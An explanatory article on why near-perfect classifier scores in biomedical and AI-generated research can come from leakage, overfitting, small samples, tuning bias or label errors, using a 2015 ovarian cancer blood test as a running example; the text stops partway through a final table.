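# When near-perfect results should trigger scrutiny of AI-generated scientific findings

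## What near-perfect scores, leakage and overfitting are

Many biomedical studies base their conclusions on a machine-learning model, a program that learns from examples to sort new cases into groups. If the model can tell the blood of cancer patients from the blood of healthy people, the researchers conclude that the blood contains a sign of the cancer, and a higher score makes that conclusion seem stronger. A near-perfect result is a score close to the maximum, such as an accuracy of 98% or more. Some of these results are sound, but others come from mistakes in data collection or analysis, and readers can't tell which from the score alone. This problem is older than today's AI, but it has become more pressing now that AI systems can run studies themselves.

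A blood test for ovarian cancer shows how a near-perfect result comes about. The disease causes almost no symptoms until a late stage, when fewer than 44% of patients survive five years; with early treatment, about 90% do. *Highly-accurate metabolomic detection of early-stage ovarian cancer* (Gaul, Mezencev and colleagues, 2015) reported a way to identify the early disease with 100% accuracy. The team had blood serum from 46 patients and 49 healthy women of similar age. A mass spectrometer, an instrument that separates molecules by weight, picked up more than 4,000 signals in the serum. The team filtered these down to 255, then used a learning algorithm to find the most informative ones, which left 16. Each was a candidate biomarker, a measurable biological quantity that helps to detect or predict a disease.

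The model itself is simple. For each woman it multiplies every measurement *x* by a weight *w*, adds up the products and adds a constant *b*:

score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₁₆x₁₆ + b

A positive score means "cancer" and a negative one "healthy". The algorithm sets the weights from training data, which are cases that come with their true diagnosis. Scoring the model on those same cases would prove little, since the algorithm chose the weights to fit them. The cleanest test uses a held-out test set, which researchers keep apart from all model building and use once, at the end. But with only 95 women, setting cases aside would leave fewer to learn from. Gaul and colleagues instead used cross-validation, which means training on part of the data, testing on the rest, and repeating this with different parts. They trained on 94 women, tested on the one left out, and repeated this until each of the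 95 had been the test case.

### Reading the score

Gaul and colleagues published percentages for the model before and after they narrowed down the measurements. With groups of 46 and 49, only one set of counts fits those percentages.

| | All 255 measurements | 16 selected measurements |
|---|---|---|
| Patients the model called "cancer" | 31 of 46 | 46 of 46 |
| Patients it missed | 15 | 0 |
| Healthy women it called "healthy" | 28 of 49 | 49 of 49 |
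| False alarms | 21 | 0 |
| Sensitivity (share of patients found) | 31/46 = 67% | 100% |
| Specificity (share of healthy women cleared) | 28/49 = 57% | 100% |
| Precision (share of "cancer" calls that are right) | 31/52 = 60% | 100% |
| Accuracy (share of all calls that are right) | 59/95 = 62% | 100% |

Calling every woman healthy would have given an accuracy of 52%, so the first model was only a little better than useless.

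All these figures depend on the cutoff score that separates "cancer" from "healthy". AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't depend on a cutoff. It is the share of all possible pairs of one patient and one healthy woman, here 46 × 49 = 2,254 pairs, in which the patient has the higher score. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) explains that a model with no ability to tell the groups apart gets 0.5 and a perfect one gets 1. With the 16 measurements, every patient scored above zero and every healthy woman below it, so the AUROC is 1. The table doesn't contain enough information to calculate the earlier model's AUROC. The patient certainly scored higher in the 31 × 28 = 868 pairs of a detected patient and a correctly cleared woman, and lower in the 15 × 21 = 315 pairs of a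 missed patient and a healthy woman wrongly flagged as having cancer. The order of the remaining pairs depends on the individual scores, so the AUROC could be anywhere from 0.39 to 0.86.

AUPRC is the area under a different curve, which plots precision against sensitivity (also called recall) for every possible cutoff. Precision falls steeply when a disease is rare, and ovarian cancer affects about 0.1% of the general population. Gaul and colleagues say a useful screening test needs a sensitivity of at least 75% and a specificity of at least 99.6%. Among 100,000 women, a test that just met those figures would find 75 of the 100 cancers and raise about 400 false alarms, so only 16% of its alarms would be right. With the same sensitivity and specificity, more than 99% of its alarms would be right if it were used on equal numbers of patients and healthy women.

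For this reason, some researchers recommend AUPRC over AUROC when positive cases are rare. But Van Calster and colleagues see no grounds for calling AUROC misleading, and they object that AUPRC has no clear interpretation and shifts with how common the disease is. Either way, readers need to know the share of positive cases to interpret an AUPRC, because that share is the score a model gets by guessing. An AUPRC of 0.48 would be no better than guessing in the ovarian cancer sample but remarkable in the general population.

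A sample of 49 healthy women is also too small to establish that a test is specific enough for screening. A test with a true specificity of 94%, which is far too low for that use, would still classify all 49 as healthy about one time in twenty.

### Overfitting and leakage

Data are high-dimensional when they contain many more measurements per sample than there are samples. Studies of genes, proteins and metabolites (the small molecules in the ovarian cancer test) usually produce data of this kind, and electronic health records can too. Rahnenführer, De Bin and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical analysis of high-dimensional biomedical data*, say that inadequate sample size is an important reason why many results from such data fail to reproduce. Measuring the same blood twice shows how consistent the instrument is but doesn't add another person to the sample. Gaul and colleagues, who ran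 every sample in duplicate, rightly averaged the two runs and counted 95 cases, not 190.

With so many measurements to choose from, an algorithm will find some that match the diagnosis by chance in this group of people and in no other. Overfitting means fitting these chance patterns, and it leads to a drop in performance on new cases. Adding variables improves the fit to the sample but may worsen predictions outside it, according to *Interpretable and Predictive Models Based on High‐Dimensional Data in Ecology and Evolution*, which compared nine statistical methods on simulated data and found overfitting typical of many of them. The gap between performance on the sample and on new data narrowed with more observations, stronger effects and fewer variables. For example, a breast cancer blood test listed in the review *Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy in Breast Cancer Detection* reached 99%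 accuracy on the training data, but 92% sensitivity and 95% specificity on the test cases.

Feature selection, the choice of which measurements a model may use, is a common defence against overfitting, but it is also the weak point of the ovarian cancer study. Gaul and colleagues started with 255 measurements and removed them one at a time. At each step they trained 95 models, each with a different woman left out, averaged each measurement's weight across the models, and discarded the measurement that mattered least. They then picked the set with the best score. Each woman was included in 94 of the 95 models, so her diagnosis helped to decide which measurements stayed. The model later tested on her therefore used measurements that had been kept partly because they fitted her data. The paper describes a further check with a second statistical method as independent validation, but that check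 used the same 16 measurements and the same 95 women, so it has the same problem. A clean test would have repeated the whole elimination 95 times, each time without the woman about to be tested.

This is an example of leakage, which means building or testing a model with information that would not be available when somebody uses it on new cases. Leakage is harder to notice than overfitting because it spoils the test itself, so the score stays high, whereas an overfitted model's score drops on a properly run test.

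The 16 metabolites may still be useful. The team spread patients and healthy women evenly over eight laboratory batches, which guards against batch effects, differences between groups that come from how samples are handled or measured. In the university's announcement, Georgia Tech's *Metabolic Profiles Distinguish Early Stage Ovarian Cancer with Unprecedented Accuracy*, the biologist John McDonald said that "the algorithm has no idea what these compounds are" and found it encouraging that earlier research had linked many of them to the disease. He also said that the team planned to validate the findings in much larger samples. Still, the 100% score provides very little evidence of how the test would do on women outside the study. The elimination affected every score except the 62%, and the paper doesn't show how much a selection without leakage would have raised it.

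McDonald and one other member of the 2015 team later took part in a larger study, *A Personalized Probabilistic Approach to Ovarian Cancer Diagnostics* (Ban, Housley and colleagues, 2023). It reported 93% accuracy on 431 patients and 133 healthy women, a sample in which calling everybody a patient would be 76% accurate. The perfect score did not recur in this larger sample, but the team had built a new classifier on a different mix of people, so the fall from 100% to 93% does not measure the leakage in the first study.

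External validation is stronger evidence. Researchers test a fixed model on independently collected data, usually from another place or a later time. Van Calster and colleagues give an example from the same disease. ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, was developed on data from 5,909 people between 1999 and 2012. On 894 women from 2015 to 2019, it had an AUROC of 0.91. All of those women had a tumour, so the task was different and the score is not directly comparable with the 100%, but it is more informative for a doctor.

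### Three families of leakage

Selecting measurements on the full dataset is one of eight types of leakage that Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, sort into three families. (Their running list, Princeton's *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, had reached 648 affected papers by May 2024.)

The ovarian cancer study falls into the category of leakage called a lack of clean separation between training and test data. So does a mistake with oversampling, in which analysts with too few patients balance the groups by adding artificial patients made from the real ones. If they do this before splitting the data, versions of the same patient end up in both the training and test sets.

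Another kind of leakage comes from illegitimate features, which are measurements that nobody would have at the moment of prediction or that reveal the answer. One study predicted high blood pressure partly from whether the patient was taking drugs for it. No statistical routine can catch this by itself, because deciding whether a feature is legitimate takes knowledge of the medical problem.

In the remaining family, the test set does not come from the population the claim is about. A study of autism left out borderline cases, which are often the hardest to diagnose, so it tested its model on easier cases than a clinic would see. Kapoor and Narayanan also include in this family a study of tissue images that claimed to predict gene mutations in new patients but had images of the same patients in both training and test data. The breast cancer blood test may have the same problem. Its 148 donors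 supplied 444 samples, three each, and *Surface-Enhanced Raman Spectroscopy in Breast Cancer Detection* mentions no report that the researchers kept each donor's samples together when they split the data.

Kapoor and Narayanan count biased sampling as leakage, though earlier writers did not. They reason that it has the same cause and effect as other leakage, since the measurements are associated with the diagnosis only in this dataset and the score comes out too high. Under this broad definition, leakage includes both coding errors and decisions made years earlier about whom to recruit.

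### Two kinds of AI-generated finding

People use the phrase "AI-generated finding" in two senses. In one, humans do the research and use a model's score as evidence, as with the ovarian cancer test. Kapoor and Narayanan call this machine-learning-based science and contrast it with engineering, where a rough idea of performance is often enough to decide whether a product is ready.

In the other sense, the finding comes from a research agent, an AI system that plans, codes, runs and reports experiments with little human input. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes agents that propose hypotheses, design experiments and discover algorithms, and it treats how to validate their ideas as the biggest question for policymakers and science funders. The two senses overlap when an agent trains a classifier and reports its accuracy. There may then be no person who remembers which patients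 were used in which step, so a reader depends on provenance, the record of where each number came from and when it became available.

Checking is also becoming the slow part of research. *AI in Science* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, found that scientists who use AI report saving nearly seven hours a week. Of the 637 scientists surveyed, 44% said that their main bottleneck had shifted over two years toward later stages such as experiments and validation, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. Codreanu told Hall, in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, that among those who save time with AI, 89% spend more than a tenth of the saved time checking its output and 46% spend more than a quarter. These figures are scientists' own estimates, and the survey recruited through online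 panels, so it may have attracted frequent users of AI.

Usage records suggest that scientists check AI output unevenly. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages that 1,819 academic scientists sent to ChatGPT, and found that the scientists asked it to clarify, check or revise its output after about a third of requests. The messages do not record what the scientists later checked in the laboratory.

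Some kinds of results take more work to check than others. A computer can test a mathematical proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory to learn what it does. A classifier's score is awkward because it looks like the outcome of a test that somebody has already done. Luck in a small sample, leakage and a strong biological signal can each produce 100% accuracy. What should a reader infer from a score that looks too good, and what should be done next?

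## How few samples and many measurements give perfect scores by chance

A gene unrelated to a disease can still perfectly separate patients from healthy people in a small sample. Suppose a laboratory measures such a gene in five patients and five healthy controls, then ranks the ten people by value. The patients can occupy 252 different sets of five ranks, all equally likely because the gene is unrelated to the disease. In two of these sets, the top five ranks and the bottom five, the groups don't overlap. The gene therefore has a 2/252 chance, or about 0.8%, of separating the groups perfectly.

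But laboratories rarely measure just one gene. Among 6,000 useless genes, the expected number of perfect ones is 6,000 × 2/252, or about 48. Each of them has an accuracy of 100% and an AUROC of 1 on these ten people, and would do no better than a coin toss on the eleventh. In larger groups the number falls very fast:

| Patients and controls | Possible arrangements of ranks | Expected perfect genes among 6,000 useless ones |
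|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 252 | 48 |
| 10 and 10 | 184,756 | 0.065 |
| 20 and 20 | about 138 billion | 0.00000009 |

These averages assume that no two people have the same value for a gene. They hold even if genes rise and fall together, as they do in real tissue. Genes with perfect scores then tend to appear together, so many studies would find none and a few would find hundreds.

A single gene that separates 20 patients from 20 controls is therefore not a chance result of searching through 6,000 genes. But most classifiers combine several measurements, and combinations can separate groups by chance much more easily.

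### Combining measurements

The ovarian cancer model multiplied each measurement by a weight and added the results. Each person is a point in a space with one axis per measurement, and a model of this kind divides that space with a flat boundary (a line for two measurements, a plane for three). A labelling assigns "patient" or "healthy" to every point. It is linearly separable if some flat boundary puts all the patients on one side and all the healthy people on the other.

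For *n* people there are 2ⁿ labellings. The number that are separable appears in Cover (1964), in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units*, a technical report that came a year before the better-known journal paper:

C(n, d) = 2 × [ binomial(n−1, 0) + binomial(n−1, 1) + … + binomial(n−1, d−1) ]

Here binomial(n−1, k) is the number of ways to choose *k* things out of *n*−1, and *d* is the number of weights the algorithm can adjust, which is one per measurement plus one for the constant *b*.

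The proof adds one person at a time. Take a separable labelling of the first *n* people. A newcomer falls on one side of the boundary, so at least one label for the newcomer keeps the whole group separable. Both labels work only if some boundary can pass exactly through the newcomer's point while separating everybody else. Forcing the boundary through a point removes one adjustable weight, so this is possible for C(n, d−1) of the labellings. That gives C(n+1, d) = C(n, d) + C(n, d−1), and repeating the step gives the formula. With two genes and three people, for example, all 8 labellings are separable. A fourth person brings the count to 8 + 6 = 14 out of 16. If the four points form a square, the two exceptions are the labellings that put the patients at opposite corners.

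The formula requires the points to be in general position. With *m* measurements, this means that no *m*+1 people lie on the same flat surface. Finely graded measurements satisfy this almost automatically, but duplicated samples or coarse counts may not. The measurements can otherwise have any distribution and be correlated with each other. For 40 people, the formula gives these shares:

| Measurements in the model | Share of labellings that are separable |
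|---|---|
| 5 | 0.0001% |
| 10 | 0.2% |
| 15 | 10% |
| 19 | 50% |
| 23 | 90% |
| 39 or more | 100% |

With 19 measurements and a constant, the sum contains the first 20 of 40 binomial coefficients, which by symmetry are exactly half the total. With 39 measurements there are as many weights as people, so the algorithm can always solve for weights that give everybody the right answer. (The shares cover all labellings, including lopsided ones such as one patient and 39 controls, which are easier to separate. For 20 patients and 20 controls, the shares below 100% would be somewhat lower.)

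A study with 40 people and thousands of genes can always reach 100% accuracy on its training data, even if coin tosses determined the diagnoses.

In large datasets, perfect separation changes abruptly from almost never possible to almost always possible as measurements are added. *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (Candès and Sur, 2018) gives the threshold for normally distributed measurements. If the labels are noise and the two groups are equal in size, separation becomes almost certain once the number of measurements exceeds half the number of samples. If 90% of the samples belong to one group, the threshold falls to about a quarter of the number of samples. A real signal lowers it further. Perfect separation of the training data is therefore expected in wide datasets, with or without a real signal.

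A perfect boundary also reveals very little about how to classify new people. Cover calls a new case ambiguous if two perfect boundaries could disagree on it, one labeling it a patient and the other labeling it healthy. For random labels that happen to be separable, the formula in the 1964 report implies that about 75% of new cases are ambiguous with 40 people and 19 measurements, and practically all are with 39 measurements. With 400 people and 19 measurements, about 5% are. Predictions on real data can be more reliable than these figures suggest, because Cover did not account for patients often resembling each other or for many algorithms placing the boundary in the middle of the gap between groups.

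### Choosing the best measurements

Researchers have a good reason to use only some of their measurements. In a simulation in *Challenges of Big Data Analysis* (2013), two groups of 100 differed in only 10 of 1,000 measurements. The best two measurements separated the groups easily, but using all 1,000 made them hard to tell apart because the irrelevant measurements added noise that hid the differences. But choosing the best measurements brings back the problem of the 48 perfect genes.

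How good does the best useless measurement look? Zhang (2015), in *Spherical Cap Packing Asymptotics and Rank-Extreme Detection*, gives a formula for the strongest correlation between an outcome and *p* unrelated measurements in *n* samples:

largest correlation ≈ √(1 − p^(−2/(n−2)))

The formula assumes that the measurements are normally distributed and independent, but the outcome can be anything, including a diagnosis. For 40 samples and 10,000 measurements, it gives a correlation of 0.62, and Zhang's correction for finite data lowers the typical value to about 0.59. A gene with that correlation would put roughly three quarters of the 40 people in the right group. Increasing the number of measurements to a million would raise the formula's result only to 0.72, while 400 samples with 10,000 measurements would lower it to about 0.2.

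Combinations of selected measurements can reach much higher correlations by chance. Fan, Shao and Zhou (2015), in *Are Discoveries Spurious?*, took data on 90 people with 47,292 gene probes, each of which measures the activity of a gene, and predicted one gene's activity from all the other probes. A standard selection method kept 25 probes, and their best combination had a correlation of 0.92 with the target. Fan and colleagues estimated that the best 25 probes for matching pure noise would typically reach a correlation of 0.995. Of the selections they list, only those with two or three probes had a correlation above the level that noise exceeds one time in ten.

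Datasets with real effects can often fail this benchmark, because it compares an ordinary selection method with the best of all possible choices. In simulations with 100 samples and four real effects among 400 measurements, 40% to 70% of the datasets failed it. So the 25 probes may well contain something real, but a correlation of 0.92 is poor evidence that they do.

The ovarian cancer test from the previous section is a similar case. If coin tosses had decided the 95 women's diagnoses, the chance that a linear model could perfectly separate the two groups using 16 metabolites named in advance would be about 3 in 100 billion, by Cover's formula. But the algorithm picked its 16 from 255 metabolites, which can be done in about 9 × 10²⁴ ways. Multiplying the two numbers shows that, on average, more than 200 trillion sets of 16 metabolites would separate the coin-toss diagnoses without error.

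An average doesn't guarantee that every dataset contains such a set, or that removing metabolites one at a time would find it. Gaul and colleagues also used cross-validation, which is a stricter requirement than separation. But the small size of the final model offers little protection against a perfect score by chance when the algorithm had so many small models to choose from.

### Luck on held-out cases

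A held-out test set avoids all of this, because its cases weren't used to choose the measurements or the weights. But if the test set is small, a model can still get a perfect score by chance. A model with a true accuracy of *p* gets 20 new cases right with probability p²⁰. If *p* is 83%, that is about 2.5%, the usual cutoff at each end of a 95% interval. The exact 95% interval for 20 correct answers out of 20 therefore runs from 83% to 100%, so a doctor who relied on such a test could still be wrong about one patient in six.

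The interval assumes that the researchers tried one model. Suppose instead that they tried 1,000 pipelines, where a pipeline is a full analysis procedure, from cleaning the data to setting the weights. If none of the pipelines has learned anything and each guesses independently on the 20 test cases, a given pipeline has a 0.6% chance (6,196 in 1,048,576) of getting at least 16 right. The chance that all 1,000 get fewer than 16 right is (1 − 0.0059)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.3%, so the best pipeline will almost certainly score 80% or more.

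| Held-out cases | Lower 95% limit for accuracy after a perfect score | Typical best score among 1,000 guessing pipelines |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 69% | 100% |
| 20 | 83% | 85% |
| 50 | 93% | 72% |
| 100 | 96% | 66% |
| 500 | 99.3% | 57% |

If 1,000 pipelines guess at random on 20 test cases, the chance that any of them gets a perfect score is about one in 1,000. If each pipeline instead has a mediocre true accuracy of 80%, it gets all 20 right about 1% of the time, and at least one of the 1,000 is almost certain to get a perfect score. With 100 test cases, the chance that any of these pipelines gets a perfect score is about two in ten million.

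Variants of a real pipeline are less independent than this. They make many of the same mistakes on the same cases, so 1,000 variants count as fewer than 1,000 separate attempts. But people tend to forget or leave out the variants that failed, and a research agent can run many with little human effort. A reader who sees only the winning score can't tell which row and column of the table apply.

### Cross-validation with few samples

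Cross-validation lets researchers test on every case they have, but it doesn't give them more cases. In *Cross-validation failure*, Varoquaux (2017) measured how far its scores fall from true accuracy. The simulations compared the cross-validated score of a linear classifier, whose true accuracy was about 75%, with its accuracy on 10,000 new samples. Together with results from real brain scans, they gave typical error margins of ±15 percentage points with 30 samples, ±10 with 100, ±6 with 300 and ±3 with 1,000. If the scores behaved like simple coin tosses, the margin with 100 samples would be ±7 points. The actual margin is wider partly because the trained model itself changes with the sample.

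Published error bars often hide this. Many researchers calculate them from the variation in scores between the parts of the data that take turns as the test set. The models tested on those parts share most of their training data, so the scores are not independent, and in Varoquaux's simulations the resulting error bars were at best 70% of the true size. *Validating the Validation* (2019) adapted the simulation to AUROC for a study of models that predict drug activity, and also found that error bars were often too narrow.

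Varoquaux then tried almost 50 common pipelines on data with no signal. The data were brain scans of one person looking at pictures of faces and places, with the labels swapped in every second session so that the true accuracy was 50%. With all 12 sessions, the pipelines scored between 44% and 52%. The best score rose to 57% with six sessions and 71% with four. The pipelines differed only in ordinary choices, such as how much to smooth the images and how many points in the brain to keep.

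Similarly, reported accuracy in brain-imaging studies tends to fall as the studies get larger. Small studies that reach high accuracy by chance are easier to publish, which would explain the trend. But larger studies also tend to include more varied patients, who are harder to classify, and Varoquaux doesn't claim to have separated the two explanations.

Tuning a learning algorithm is a common way of trying many pipelines, though it doesn't look like a search. Most algorithms have settings that the researcher must choose, and a natural method is to cross-validate each setting and keep the one with the lowest error. Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, tested what happens if researchers then report that lowest error as the result. They generated at least 1,000 datasets with 20 samples in each of two groups and 6,000 features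 of pure noise, so the true error was always 50%. With a classifier that has a single setting to tune, the lowest cross-validated error averaged 38%, and it was below 30% on 18.5% of the datasets. With another standard classifier, a support vector machine, it averaged 42%, even though Varma and Simon correctly repeated the feature selection inside every round of cross-validation.

Suppose a researcher compares *K* equally good settings and chooses the one with the lowest cross-validated error. If each error estimate is as likely to be too low as too high, and the estimates are independent, the lowest will be too low with probability 1 − (1/2)ᴷ, which is about 99.9% for ten settings.

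The remedy is nested cross-validation. Researchers set some samples aside, do all the tuning by cross-validation on the rest, test the tuned model on the held-out samples, and then repeat the procedure with other samples held out. On the noise data, this gave an average error of 54%, which is slightly too high because each model was trained on 39 samples instead of 40.

The same correction matters on real data. *Correcting for selection bias via cross-validation in the classification of microarray data* (McLachlan, Chevelu and Zhu, 2008) describes using the activity of 5,422 genes to predict whether breast cancer would spread in 78 patients. Of the 14 sizes of gene set tried, the best had a cross-validated error of 29%. A second layer of cross-validation, which corrected for picking the best size, raised the estimated error to 37%. Predicting that no patient's cancer would spread would have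 been wrong for 44% of patients.

Tuning a useless model on its cross-validation score typically gives it an apparent accuracy of perhaps 60% or 70%. Getting close to 100% from noise with 40 samples usually requires a more serious breach of the separation between training and test data, such as choosing the genes on the full dataset before cross-validation. Maindonald and Burden (2005), in *Selection bias in plots of microarray or other data*, did this with random numbers for 24 imaginary samples and obtained a plot with clearly separate groups. The groups disappeared when they repeated the selection within each round of cross-validation.

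### When luck is no longer an explanation

A perfect score is stronger evidence when it covers more independent cases and follows fewer attempts. A perfect score on 10 or 20 cases may be due to chance, especially if the model is moderately good and the researchers tried many versions. With a few hundred held-out cases, chance is no longer a plausible explanation. A pipeline that guesses would need around 10⁹⁰ attempts to get 300 cases right. Even a model with a true accuracy of 90% would do so only about twice in 100 trillion attempts.

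Something in the data must then really distinguish the groups. It could be the disease, but it could also be leakage or an artefact such as a batch effect. Testing more cases of the same kind makes the score more precise but won't show which of these explains it. If a laboratory processed all the patients' samples on Monday and all the controls' on Tuesday, a classifier that picks up the difference between the two days will do as well on 30,000 samples as on 300.

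The arithmetic also applies only if the cases are independent. Three samples from one woman, as in the breast cancer study in the previous section, are closer to one case than to three.

The ovarian cancer test classified all 95 women correctly, which at face value would put its true accuracy above 96%. Luck in a test without leakage can't plausibly explain this score. It therefore reflects a real difference in the blood, leakage from selecting metabolites using data from all 95 women, or both.

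## How high an honest model can score, and what a higher score implies

After ruling out luck, reviewers can compare a high score with the highest score a sound model could reach on the same task. For most medical questions, that limit is below 100% because sick and healthy people often have similar measurements and some recorded diagnoses are wrong. A score above the limit needs another explanation.

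### Overlap between the groups

A blood marker might be normally distributed, with the same spread in patients and healthy people but a higher average in patients. If the averages are two standard deviations apart and the groups are equally large, the best cutoff lies halfway between them and puts 84% of people in the right group. No algorithm can do better with this marker alone, because the two groups' values overlap. An accuracy of 99% would require a gap of almost 4.7 standard deviations.

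The Bayes error is the lowest error rate that any classifier could reach with the given measurements, here 16%. Ishida, Yamane and colleagues (2022), in *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?*, use a simple formula for it. Let *p* be the probability that a person with certain measurements has the disease. The best classifier picks the likelier answer and is wrong with probability *p* or 1 − *p*, whichever is smaller. Averaging over everybody gives

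Bayes error = average of min(p, 1 − p)

The lowest error rate a model can achieve is zero only if the measurements determine the right answer in every case. Ishida and colleagues note that this minimum tends to be low for everyday photographs and higher for medical images, where even specialists can disagree.

Better measurements, or more of them, can lower the Bayes error. Taken at face value, the ovarian cancer test's perfect score implies an accuracy of at least 96%. For the test to be even that accurate, the average combined scores of patients and healthy women would have to differ by about 3.5 standard deviations. Sixteen metabolites could achieve this if they varied independently within each group and each differed by about 0.9 standard deviations, which would let any one of them classify 67% of women correctly. Metabolites that rise and fall together would usually need larger differences.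 The perfect score is therefore possible, but it would require large biological differences between the two groups.

In practice nobody knows *p*, but researchers can estimate it by asking many experts to label each case. If nine out of ten doctors see a tumour in a scan, that scan counts as 0.1 in the average. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (Ushio, Ishida and Sugiyama, 2025) points out that a score close to or above the resulting limit may be a sign that the model was trained on the test set.

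But the estimate of the Bayes error can be wrong. It tends to be too low when few experts label each case, and it is always zero when only one does. It can also be too high, as it was for CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs. Volunteers relabelled the test images after they had been shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, whereas the original labels came largely from the full-size pictures. The volunteers' disagreements implied a Bayes error above the error rate of a modern neural network, which was 0.05% on a two-class version of the task. Ushio and colleagues explain that the volunteers had a harder task than the original labellers, so their uncertainty overstated the limit. When a model's error rate is below the estimated limit, both the model and the estimate need checking.

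### Imprecise measurements

When a model predicts a number, measurement error in that number limits the model's score. The reliability of a psychological test, for example, is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between people. The rest is noise, which no model can predict, so a model's R² (the share of variation it explains) can't be expected to exceed the test's reliability.

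Gell, Eickhoff and colleagues (2024), in *How measurement noise limits the accuracy of brain-behaviour predictions*, added noise to reliable test scores and tried to predict them from brain scans. For a measure of overall cognition, R² fell by about half, from 0.23 to 0.12, when reliability dropped from about 0.9 to about 0.6. The theoretical limit falls by only a third over that range. The rest of the loss probably arose because the model was also trained on noisier scores.

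Chemists face a similar limit when they predict how well a substance dissolves. *DISSOLVR* (2026) reports that laboratories measuring the same compound typically disagree by 0.6 to 0.8 units on a logarithmic scale, a factor of four to six, and calls this a "practical hard ceiling" for models that learn from mixed published data. Repeated measurements within one laboratory often agree to within 0.2 units. A typical error of 0.3 would therefore be plausible for a model tested on one careful laboratory's data, but suspicious for one tested on values from many laboratories.

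### Wrong labels

A model that always recognised a disease would still lose a point whenever the recorded diagnosis was wrong. Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of labels that are wrong, and assume that the wrong labels fall at random, regardless of the patient's measurements. With two possible answers, the model matches the label if both are right, which has probability a(1 − e), or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − a)e. So

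measured accuracy = a(1 − e) + (1 − a)e = e + a(1 − 2e)

As long as *e* is below one half, the measured accuracy rises with *a* and reaches its maximum of 1 − *e*, the label-noise ceiling, when the model is perfect. If 10% of labels are wrong, a perfect model is expected to score 90%, and a model that is right 80% of the time is expected to score 74%.

*Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (Chen, Ye and colleagues, 2020) proves that the same ceiling holds for more than two groups, provided that errors depend only on the true group and the correct label is the most common one in each group. The ceiling applies to new cases, since a flexible model can memorise wrong labels in its training data. The paper gives an example with eight possible inputs and labels that are wrong a quarter of the time. A classifier fitted to eight training cases matched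 every label but was right about only 75% of inputs. With 32 training cases, the best possible match with the labels was 75%, and the classifier that achieved it was right about every input.

A study might report 99% accuracy on 200 held-out cases when 10% of the diagnoses used as labels are wrong. Its model matched 198 labels. A perfect model would match 180 on average, and usually between 172 and 188. It could match 198 only if no more than two labels were wrong, which has a chance of about two in ten million. On 20 cases, a perfect model would match every label 12% of the time, so a small test can exceed the 90% ceiling by luck.

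The result also depends on knowing the error rate. If only 2% of labels were wrong, a perfect model would match at least 198 of them about 24% of the time. An error rate from another hospital or another decade may not apply.

A misdiagnosis rate near 10% is realistic for some diseases. *Validating the Accuracy of Parkinson's Disease Clinical Diagnosis* compared Parkinson's diagnoses made during life with post-mortem examinations and found that 91% were correct. For the wider group of disorders that resemble Parkinson's, *Refining the diagnostic accuracy of Parkinsonian disorders using metaphenomic annotation* reports that up to one in five diagnoses are wrong, even in expert clinics.

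Labels in standard machine learning benchmarks are also imperfect. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) used an algorithm to flag doubtful labels in ten widely used test sets and had five people review each flagged label selected for checking. They estimate that at least 3.3% of labels are wrong on average. The figure is 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, and about 6% for ImageNet, a large set of photographs. If the errors are random, a score of 99% would be ordinary on MNIST but impossible for an honest model on ImageNet.

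Faulty tests can have the same effect as wrong labels. SWE-bench Verified measures how well AI systems fix software problems, using automated tests to check each fix. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* reports an audit of 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them. At least 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 16% of the whole benchmark, had tests that reject correct solutions. A system could still pass such a task if its solution happened to take the form the test requires, so 84% is only a rough limit, but a score far above it would need an explanation.

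### When models learn the labelling errors

The ceiling disappears if the labelling errors are predictable from the inputs. For example, if doctors regularly mistake one disease for another with similar symptoms, a model trained on their diagnoses can learn to make the same mistake, and the test will count it as correct.

In the example of 200 cases, suppose exactly 20 labels are wrong. A model that matched 198 labels must have reproduced at least 18 of the wrong ones. Its true accuracy is then between 89% and 91%, depending on whether the two labels it didn't match were right or wrong. So the 99% can't be the model's accuracy at finding the disease, whether it came from leakage or from copying the doctors. It might still accurately measure how well the model predicts what doctors write down.

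Foody (2023), in *Challenges in the real world use of classification accuracy metrics*, shows how much label errors can distort a classifier's measured accuracy. Measured accuracy is usually too low when the classifier's errors are unrelated to those in the labels, but too high when the errors are strongly related. In one simulation, 30% of the labels were wrong, and the classifier was no better than a coin toss but shared all of those errors. It would appear to be 80% accurate, because it matched the labels in the 50% of cases it got right and in the 30% where both were wrong.

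This also happens without simulation. Northcutt and colleagues found that larger image classifiers agreed with the wrong labels in the test set more often than smaller ones did, and did worse on the same images once people had corrected the labels. They stress that the larger models had learned mistakes that recur in new data, which is different from ordinary overfitting. In medicine, *TRIAGE* warns that a model can look accurate because it reproduces past diagnostic bias. For example, if doctors tend to overlook a disease in women, a model that also overlooks it will score well.

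### From a high score to the probability of a flaw

Few tasks have a ceiling that anybody knows exactly. A reader can still estimate how likely a flaw is by comparing how often flawed and sound studies produce such a score. Bayes' rule gives the answer:

P(flaw | high score) = P(flaw) × P(high score | flaw) / P(high score)

In an invented example, 300 of 1,000 studies of a difficult diagnosis have a serious flaw such as leakage. Of those 300, 60 (20%) report a score above 0.98, compared with 7 (1%) of the 700 sound studies. A study with such a score therefore has about a 90% chance (60 in 67) of being flawed.

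For an easy task, half of the sound studies might score that high. That would be 350 sound studies against the same 60 flawed ones, and the probability of a flaw would be only about 15%. Other assumptions give other answers:

| Share of sound studies that score above 0.98 | Probability of a flaw if 10% of all studies are flawed | Probability of a flaw if 30% are flawed |
|---|---|---|
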